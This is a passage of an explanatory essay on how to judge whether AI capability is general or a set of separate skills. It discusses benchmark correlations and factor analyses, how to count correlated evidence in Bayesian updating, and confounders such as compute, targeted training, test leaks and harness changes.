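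This procedure would give each model a single capability number even if the models had nothing like a single ability, so the existence of the index is no evidence for the single-ability theory. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture everything and that they chose it for simplicity. The index's accuracy is some evidence for the theory. The equation explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

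Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimised for different things. Epoch has since described a second component that sets Claude models apart.

The index is least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. If nearly every model scores close to 0% on a benchmark, any estimate of where the curve will start to climb is a guess, and Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A forecaster who used these estimates to predict when models will solve a new benchmark would tend to choose too late a date.

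### How closely the scores move together

The largest early study took its methods directly from human intelligence testing. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face, many of them near-copies of one another. Because copies make a sample look larger than it is, Ilić and Gignac removed models with nearly identical results or names, which left 591. They chose twelve tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They put the corresponding figures for people at 0.45 to 0.50 and 40% to 50%.

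These figures don't show that AI models have more general intelligence than people. The models ranged from tiny to very large, and any sample that varied will have high correlations because its worst members do badly on everything. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the tests measure intelligence or *achievement*, meaning what a model has learned. A school that teaches every subject well would produce pupils with high marks in all of them. Missing-ingredient theorists prefer the achievement reading, since a model could have learned an enormous amount and still do poorly on problems unlike its training data.

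Kearns measured how much of the correlation comes from the size of the models. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and following logical deductions. Correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. When Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, the average fell to 0.48. Larger models do better on most tasks, but even among models of the same size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

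Kearns also found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and seemed to be a proxy for model size. A new analysis that controlled for size and converted the scores to a logistic scale produced two factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. But converting the scores without controlling for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor in two, and controlling for size made little further difference.

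Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. It analysed the July 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which had enough scores to use for 421 configurations. A configuration is a model at one setting for how long it reasons. The main findings come from the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, whereas random data would rarely produce one above 1.79.

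Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the main factor (an R² of 0.505). When Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had set a drop of 15 percentage points in advance as the threshold for a large effect, and reported the prediction as failed because the drop was 14.9. The uncertainty matters more than the near miss, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. Zhu also warns against treating the date effect as an artifact. Newer models are better, so the adjustment removes real progress along with anything else that changed over time.

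Zhu mainly asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something that the eight others don't. A structural test and a predictive test gave different answers. In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, since parallel analysis kept only one factor for all twelve. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, while three factors explained 81%. This small improvement appeared with linear prediction but reversed with decision trees.

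Both results can be true. A minor ability may improve predictions slightly but be too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 96. To predict how a new model will do on a particular test, a forecaster should therefore look at its results on similar tests as well as its overall index. The predictive result gives the many-skills theory little support, though, because three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks better, and because a single-ability theorist can accept a few minor abilities alongside a dominant one.

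Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three, from 29 models on 27 tasks, and another that found eight, from 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise because researchers apply factor analysis to sets of tests that are too narrow for it. Sample size also matters, because small factors are much easier to tell from chance in a large sample. Kearns's parallel analysis kept five factors with thousands of models, while Zhu's kept one with 96.

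### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He used four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released from April to September 2024, and 64% among later models, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that developers are now specialising and that models are acquiring new dimensions of ability.

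The three periods contain only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a change. With four models, a table can't have more than three components, so the first must capture at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. The recent models also scored close to full marks on several of the tests, and small differences between such scores are mostly noise. When Krakauer added models to one growing sample in order of release, the first component captured more than 90% of the variation throughout. The fall is therefore a reason to collect more data on recent models, but it should hardly change anyone's confidence in the three theories.

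He also removed the first component from a set of five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but removing the component would by itself produce an average of about −0.25. The five tests had almost equal weights in it, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, as we might expect if reasoning and routine execution were partly separate skills.

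Krakauer's most reliable result came from 19 models that had taken all five tests. Removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Time therefore accounts for some of the correlation but not most of it, which agrees with what Kearns found for size.

Epoch AI reported a similar pattern in its own collection of benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although these two figures also appear reversed in Epoch's notes. Epoch warns that tests covering a long period tend to have higher correlations. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

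The general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor across ten ordinary benchmarks and 156 models. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also had a written description, which added no new information. The format made no significant difference to the eleven people who took the test. A table of benchmarks that rely mostly on text would miss this weakness and make the models' abilities look more uniform than they are.

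### Why capability has no fixed unit

A forecaster who accepts a single index may still want to know how large a gain is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure can show this. On a thermometer, going from 10°C to 20°C adds as much temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, but test scores don't have equal intervals like these. If Alice gets 3 out of 10 on a mathematics test, Bob gets 4 and Carol gets 6, Carol is probably the best mathematician, but no one would conclude that her lead over Bob in ability is twice Bob's lead over Alice.

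Epoch's index has this problem too, because its intervals come from the logistic curve. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of progress, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and give different intervals. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. He is more concerned that researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the capabilities they measure.

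His main example is the faster growth that began in 2024 on both Epoch's index and METR's time horizons. That year, companies introduced reasoning models and researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. What the index measures as general capability may have shifted towards the skills that the new models were best at, which would make progress look faster. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but if it is right, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks.

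Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have equal intervals but aren't a natural unit of capability either. METR estimates that the length of task a model can complete half the time rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability increased in proportion to minutes, that single update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. Lewis points out that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a score only about six percentage points higher on METR's tasks. The same results therefore look like steady progress when measured in percentage points and explosive growth when measured in minutes.

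This argument weakens some claims more than others. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 on Epoch's index by more than GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this doesn't show that the more recent gain in ability was larger. The argument doesn't affect forecasts about particular tests, because predicting that a model will score at least 70% on a named benchmark doesn't require a scale of capability. It also has little effect on the rankings.

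Forecasters can therefore best measure breadth by counting the areas in which scores have risen. They should choose the areas in advance and use one test for each, since six mathematics tests still cover only one area. They should compare old and new models on the same version of a test with the same harness, and leave out any test on which the older model was already close to full marks, because its score could barely rise even if the ability improved. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general, so a count of rising scores may overstate how broadly the model has improved.

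### When varied evidence counts for more

Many people feel that gains in mathematics, law and robotics are stronger evidence than gains on three mathematics tests. Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repetitive evidence does, other things being equal. For example, a detective with a fingerprint and a witness has a better case than one with two photographs from the same camera, because a wrong date on the camera would spoil both photographs, while the fingerprint and the witness could only be wrong for different reasons.

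The reasoning depends on the two results being independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so that in either case learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, if the suspect is innocent, a mistaken witness doesn't make a false fingerprint match more likely. The two photographs fail this condition because the camera's clock affects both.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail even in simple cases. They considered instruments that may be unreliable, meaning they give positive results at random whether or not the hypothesis is true. Several positive results in a row from one instrument support the hypothesis and are also evidence that the instrument works, since a random one would probably have given a negative result by then. A single positive result from each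 of several instruments leaves more doubt about whether each one works. If the instruments are doubtful enough to begin with, repeated results from one can support the hypothesis more strongly than single results from several.

Zhu's twelve benchmarks are less varied than their subjects make them look. The same operator ran them all with the same harness, so a fault in the harness could distort every score. More importantly, testing many subjects does little to distinguish between the three theories of AI. It would be more useful to include both areas that developers had trained their models for and areas that they had not.

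### How many results do twelve tests amount to?

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler gave a formula for the value of overlapping sources in a 1985 paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose that n advisers each estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates has a variance of

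$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)$$

where σ² is the variance of one adviser's error. The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would be as informative as the n real ones:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Twelve advisers count as twelve if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, they count as 12 divided by 9.69, or about 1.24. Adding more advisers hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.27 here.

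| Average correlation | Where it comes from | Twelve tests count as | Limit for any number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Zhu | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| 0.73 | Ilić and Gignac | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 0.71 | Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 1.36 | 1.41 |
| 0.48 | Kearns, after removing model size | 1.91 | 2.08 |

When every pair of tests has the same correlation, the formula's denominator equals the largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the general factor. Zhu's largest eigenvalue is 9.53, close to the denominator of 9.69. A stronger general factor therefore means that the tests amount to fewer independent results.

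All of this is only an analogy for updating. Zhu's correlation of 0.79 describes differences between models, and means that a configuration that scores well on one test usually scores well on the others. To update, a forecaster needs to know how much a rise in mathematics scores this year increases the probability that law scores have risen too, if a particular theory is true.

Test scores can be uncorrelated across models even when they rise together over time. Suppose ten models released in the same week have unrelated strengths, so the correlation between their scores on twelve tests is 0. The next year, every developer doubles its computing power and scores rise on all twelve tests. Anyone who had heard about the first six rises would have expected the rest, whichever theory they believed, so the twelve rises were far from independent. Scores can also be highly correlated across models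 without gains in different subjects being closely linked. A table that runs from 2019 to 2026 will have high correlations because its oldest models fail at nearly everything, but a forecaster can't infer from those correlations how closely next year's gain in law will follow next year's gain in mathematics.

The theories also disagree about how strongly gains on different benchmarks depend on each other. A gain in programming makes a gain in law much more likely if training raises one ability, but the connection is weaker if skills are separate. This is partly why the forecaster in the example thought a rise on all twelve benchmarks was more probable under the single-ability theory. If she used the same value of r for every theory, she would discard a difference she is trying to measure.

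### Counting the twelve rises once

The correct calculation uses the probability of all the results together. For a theory T and twelve results E₁ to E₁₂, probability theory gives

$$P(E_1,\dots,E_{12}\mid T) = P(E_1\mid T)\times P(E_2\mid E_1,T)\times\cdots\times P(E_{12}\mid E_1,\dots,E_{11},T)$$

For each theory, forecasters estimate how likely a new result is, given the theory and the earlier results. After eleven rises, a twelfth may be almost certain under all three theories, which would make its likelihood ratio close to 1.

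In the example, suppose the year's results show that all twelve scores have risen. The forecaster updates once, using the probabilities she wrote down for all twelve together. This gives the single-ability theory a probability of 0.50, as she had worked out in advance.

A careless colleague starts with the same priors but treats each benchmark as an independent result with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so he raises each probability to the twelfth power. All figures are illustrative.

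| Theory | Prior | Rises counted once | Rises counted as twelve independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | 0.40 | 0.50 | about 0.97 |
| Many-skills | 0.40 | 0.375 | about 0.03 |
| Missing-ingredient | 0.20 | 0.125 | about 0.0001 |

The colleague has turned a mild preference into near certainty and given the missing-ingredient theory odds of about 8,500 to 1 against. She had assigned her probabilities to all twelve rises together, but he mistakenly applied them to each rise separately. If the rises were independent under each theory, the probability of a single rise would have to be about 0.982, 0.958 and 0.926 under the three theories for the probability of all twelve to be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The likelihood ratio between the first two theories would then be only about 1.02 per benchmark, or 1.33 across all twelve, and the colleague would also arrive at 0.50.

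He could also have noticed the problem by using the rough analogy with advisers. If he had counted the twelve benchmarks as 1.24 results instead of 12, his probability for the single-ability theory would have been about 0.52. That figure has no firm justification, but it is much closer to 0.50 than to 0.97.

In practice, people are more likely to count the same gains twice when reading the news than when doing an explicit calculation. A company announces a model with a dozen charts, reviewers repeat the strongest results, and Epoch AI adds the model to its index a few days later. The index largely summarizes scores that have already appeared. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, which it says is to be expected. A forecaster who has updated on the individual scores should not update again when the index reaches a new record.

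## Allow for causes that would raise scores under any theory

The forecaster updated on the twelve rises without considering why the scores had risen, though in practice she would know something about the causes. Developers had more money, data and practice material than the year before, and each of these could raise many scores at once whichever theory is true. Such a *shared cause* often makes the rises less surprising under every theory, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

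### More computing power and wider data

According to Epoch AI data in Kearns's thesis, the compute used to train notable models grew tenfold about every five years before the transformer appeared in 2017, and has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more text, which helps it predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to do better on most tests that use text. Spending more on compute can therefore be enough to raise scores across a whole set of benchmarks. The sign of this is that scores rise steadily with compute, whichever company made the model.

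The usual check is to compare models that used similar amounts of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) estimated a model's training compute in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B, released the following year, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The two models have similar scores. Meta had mostly spent the same compute differently, training a smaller model on more data, but someone who looked only at size would think it had learned to fit the same ability into a model one-ninth as large. This check is harder to apply to the newest models because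 companies seldom publish the figures.

A larger collection of training text can also raise many scores, because it covers more subjects. If this is the cause, the gains should be largest in the subjects that the new data covers. The ideal check is to train two models that differ only in their data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a 2026 review, recommends designs like this, which isolate one factor at a time. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison with commercial models, because each new release changes the data, the size and the training method together.

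Comparisons without such a design can mislead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models trained on English and Chinese text beat models trained mainly on English, even with equal compute. The lead was 9 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 12 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It almost disappeared once all the models had been trained on the same kinds of question, so the bilingual models probably led because their training had included more questions of that kind, not because a second language made them more capable.

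Developers can also choose general training data with particular tests in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank web documents by how similar in meaning they are to benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer could use this method to prepare a model for a test without giving it any test questions.

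### Training for the tests

*Targeted training* means training on data or exercises chosen to improve a model's performance in a particular area or on a particular test. The exercises may be reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or repairing a program, that reward a model when it succeeds. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers publish a benchmark on which models do badly, developers collect similar questions and build environments that resemble the benchmark, and models often reach its ceiling within about a year. Developers now use hundreds of billions of tokens and thousands of environments at this stage of training. If they do this for a dozen areas in the same year, scores in all of them will rise together.

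Hassid and colleagues tested how far such training can go by itself. Developers normally *pretrain* a model on a huge range of text and then train it on worked solutions. Hassid and colleagues skipped the pretraining and trained new networks only on worked solutions, either 3.2 million in mathematics or about 2.6 million in programming. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and one with 14 billion scored 51% on a test of competitive programming. Pretrained models given the same solutions did only 8 to 20 points better. On a standard mathematics test, the smallest model scored 74% with worked solutions alone, less than 9% with pretraining alone, and 90% with both.

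The makers of both datasets had removed questions that closely resembled the tests, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that a high score on a hard test can come mostly from practice on similar problems, as many-skills theorists would expect. It doesn't show that the industry could do without broad pretraining, because developers often get an existing model to write worked solutions, and that model was itself pretrained.

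Targeted training also seems to be worthwhile for developers. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that examines an AI agent's failures, identifies the capabilities it lacks, and builds exercises for each. Over ten runs, the system repeatedly found the same four gaps, which accounted for a large share of the failures. Agents trained on exercises for those gaps did better on a customer-service benchmark and a programming benchmark than agents trained on general-purpose data.

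The sign of targeted training is a large gain on one test and a much smaller gain on similar tests that the training didn't target. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) calls such gains "benchmark shadows" and notes that they can appear even if no test question has leaked. For example, a model trained mainly on documents may become very good at tests of reading documents but remain weak at broader reasoning. One check is to look at tasks outside the training, which requires experiments on transfer. Another is to give every model the same practice and see whether the newer ones are still ahead.

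### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the second check on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which means that developers had not yet trained them to follow instructions or chat. The team divided them at November 2023, because developers' technical reports from around that time began to mention practices such as adding questions and answers to the pretraining data. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

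$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the score from guessing. Scores begin to rise above guessing at c, and α sets how quickly they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next they gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The team's causal analysis estimated the newer models' remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. The newer models could therefore still have had a lead of a few points on GSM8K.

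Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models led simply because they had more practice. When the team gave extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained a similar lead. Giving all the older models the same training removed that lead.

The other experiment changed the form of the questions. Two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the team listed the answers as A, B, C and D, the newer models did better than the older ones, and when the team removed the letters from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test disappeared. The newer models had become better at lettered multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more. Memorised answers would not explain this pattern well, since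 the questions were the same in both formats.

The adjustment was less complete on some harder benchmarks, for which the team reused the same practice material.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Share of the newer models' lead that remained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | None |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | None |
| GPQA | Advanced science | Almost none |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Almost none |
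| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 60%, no longer statistically significant |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics test | 67% |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge, with harder questions | 81% |

The practice material may have been a poor match for the last two tests. For example, most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, while MMLU Pro has ten. When the team cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But this experiment can't rule out that the newer models were also better at hard problems.

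The adjustment also shrank the improvement in the best scores available for a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its apparent size. Sudden jumps in ability became less dramatic. Older models had scored close to chance on MMLU until their training compute reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to score above chance with roughly one-seventeenth of that compute.

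These results come from models that are old and small compared with the leading companies' current ones, and they are little help in estimating how much of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 comes from practice. The team found the same pattern in 36 models trained to follow instructions and chat, but outsiders can't give today's leading commercial models the same thorough retraining.

### Later versions of the test

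Two of the original team extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). They prepared 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 retrained versions, and compared the models' rankings across benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before preparation and about 88% afterwards. (The published statistic is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which rose from 0.52 to 0.76.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

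After preparation, one component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This result helps single-ability theorists because it suggests some of the apparent specialisation in AI models comes from differences in preparation. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might be better at everything because they can hold more separate skills.

Both studies had to choose practice material, which is a weakness. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used to prepare it. Their own method needs no separate dataset. The model practises on a single solved example, then answers the test questions many times and receives a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. Apart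 from that one example, it never sees the official answers. Its score varied by less than a point when they changed the example. Models that practised on half of the test did about as well on the other half, which suggests that they had not just memorised answers.

They applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in ordinary testing, but the lead almost vanished after every model had practised. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept their lead, so some training does seem to add more than familiarity with a test.

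Wang and Heckel conclude that the original model could already reason about as well as most of its successors. A many-skills theorist could reply that practice on the test questions taught the model a skill it had lacked. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but under either one, the successors' lead on the test was poor evidence that reasoning had improved in general.

### Leaked questions and faulty tests

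A leak is a narrower problem than targeted training, because the model has seen the actual test questions or close copies. It can affect many benchmarks at once, since researchers publish many tests on the web, where developers collect training text. Two signs of a leak are better scores on old questions than on equally hard new ones, and lower scores when someone rewords the questions. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem altered scores sharply, although a fragile model could show the same weakness without a leak.

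The main check is to search the training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near copies and questions with the same meaning. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) similarly audited about six million training and validation examples. It also reports that the developers of the Tülu 3 models discard a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their test suite. Only someone with access to the training data can run these searches, so outsiders depend on the developer's word. Finding no overlap also doesn't rule out targeted training, because practice problems can prepare a model for a test without copying any of it.

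SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had both leaked problems and faulty marking. It asks models to fix real bugs and marks each attempt by running software tests. In a February 2026 audit, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models failed most often (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

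That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Leaks raise scores and faulty tests lower them. When a problem has both faults, a model that writes its own correct solution may fail the test, while one that remembers the original programmers' solution will pass. A rise near the top of the scale could therefore mean better memory of the answers and no improvement in programming. OpenAI sells competing models and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. A forecaster who had it among her twelve should replace it, but only before she looks at the year's results.

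### Better harnesses and the choice of tests

A better harness can raise scores on every test that uses it, even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another. Forecasters can check for this by running the old model with the new harness. If its score rises as much as the new model's did, the harness accounts for the gain. Such a gain still matters for forecasts of what AI products will do, but it is weak evidence about what training does to a model.

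Scores can also seem to rise everywhere because of which tests people build and report. Researchers have little reason to maintain a benchmark on which no model ever improves, so tests that stay at zero get less attention. Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company's new model is no better than its old one, so each of its scores on 30 benchmarks is equally likely to go up or down by chance. There is about a 90% chance that at least twelve scores go up, and the company could announce only those.

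This kind of selection doesn't require dishonesty. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) observes that researchers who improve a model's programming tend to test it on the benchmarks closest to their own work, partly because testing is expensive. Readers then can't tell whether the model has improved at programming in general. Public leaderboards have a similar problem, because a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the one with the luckiest score. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

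A forecaster who chose her benchmarks in advance can limit the damage by looking up the results for all of them, including any the company left out. Leaderboard organizers can help by not counting small improvements. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder algorithm, which the 2026 review recommends, updates a competitor's published score only when a new entry beats their previous best by a clear margin.

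### How one explanation weakens another

Learning that one cause was present can reduce the evidence for another, even if the two causes are unrelated. Suppose a teacher meets a new pupil who has come top in a French exam. The teacher thinks 20% of pupils are gifted at languages and 10% have lived in France, and assumes the two are unrelated. A pupil with one or both advantages has a 90% chance of coming top in her group, and a pupil with neither has a 10% chance.

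The teacher should put the probability that the pupil is gifted at about 56% based on the result alone. If the teacher then learns that she grew up in Lyon, the probability falls back to 20%, because her years in France fully explain the result and the result is no longer evidence about her gift. If the teacher instead learns that she never lived in France, the probability rises to about 69%.

Targeted training can weaken the case for a general ability in the same way. A large gain in robotics is weaker evidence of general ability once a forecaster learns that the company bought thousands of robotics exercises. The purchase isn't evidence against general ability, just as growing up in Lyon doesn't make anyone worse at languages. The gain keeps more of its value as evidence if the training explains only part of it. Similarly, if pupils who were both gifted and raised in France did better than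 pupils with only one of those advantages, a top mark from a pupil raised in France would still be some evidence of a gift.

### When an adjustment removes real evidence

Single-ability theorists can reasonably object to some of these adjustments. In their theory, more compute raises general ability, which then raises scores. If a researcher removes everything that compute can predict, they also remove the effect of general ability. Medical researchers can make the same mistake when they test a drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. If they compare only patients who ended the trial with the same blood pressure, the drug will seem useless, because they have removed the difference in blood pressure through which it prevents strokes.

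The reply applies to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' main comparison. They compared models at equal compute, which left out any gain in general ability from extra compute. Their result is evidence that newer models of that period used compute hardly any better than older ones, but it doesn't rule out that extra compute raised general ability. Practice made compute a better predictor of scores. Among the older models, a simple curve based on compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice questions. Zhu risks the same mistake by removing release dates, since newer models may have more general ability.

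Many-skills theorists can raise the same objection to adjusting for targeted training, because their theory says most progress comes from such training. If researchers removed its effects and found little progress left, they would have confirmed what the theory says.

The way round this is to leave the scores alone and include the cause in the likelihoods. For two theories T₁ and T₂, results E and a known cause C, the likelihood ratio is

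$$\frac{P(C \mid T_1)}{P(C \mid T_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C, T_1)}{P(E \mid C, T_2)}$$

The first fraction compares how likely the cause was under each theory. The second compares how likely the results were under each theory, given the cause. Suppose a company doubled its compute, kept its mixture of training data the same, and saw scores rise in twelve areas. Single-ability theorists would expect the rises more confidently than many-skills theorists, so knowing about the compute could make the results *more* useful for telling the theories apart. Knowing that the company had used targeted training in all twelve areas would make the results less useful, because all three theories would then predict the rises.

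### The twelve benchmarks again

The forecaster now learns from the developers' reports that they trained for all twelve of her areas. She thinks competition would have pushed them to do this under any theory, so she sets the first fraction to 1 and then revises her likelihoods. All figures are illustrative.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of twelve rises, before she knew about the training | Probability of twelve rises, given the training | New posterior |
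|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Many-skills | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Missing-ingredient | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The missing-ingredient theory's predictions change most, because she had suspected that one or two of the benchmarks contained unfamiliar problems, and training for those areas would have made the problems more familiar. The likelihood ratio between the single-ability and many-skills theories falls from 1.33 to 1.06, and the ratio between the single-ability and missing-ingredient theories falls from 2 to 1.2, so her confidence in each theory ends up almost where it began.

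These posteriors replace the earlier ones. She has to calculate them from her original priors of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, because her earlier figure of 0.50 for the single-ability theory already reflects the twelve rises. If she applied the new likelihoods to 0.50, she would count the same rises twice and reach 0.52.

She should also check that her new likelihoods fit the old ones, since it is easy to choose convenient numbers after seeing the results. Suppose she had originally thought there was an even chance that developers would train for all twelve areas. Each of her first likelihoods should then be the average of her figures for a year with that training and a year without it. For the single-ability theory, 0.80 is the average of 0.90 with the training and 0.70 without it. The figures without the training work out at 0.35 for the many-skills theory and 0.05 for the missing-ingredient theory.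 All three figures without the training lie between 0 and 1, so her estimates are consistent. They also imply that twelve rises without the training would have favoured the single-ability theory over the many-skills theory by 2 to 1, and over the missing-ingredient theory by 14 to 1.

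## Test whether skills transfer to untrained tasks

Once the forecaster knows that developers trained for all twelve of her areas, she can learn little about the theories from the rises. She would learn more from areas that nobody had trained for. *Transfer* is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. It should be large and common if current training raises one underlying ability, but small, or limited to tasks that closely resemble the training, if skills are mostly separate.

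### Deep and contingent worlds

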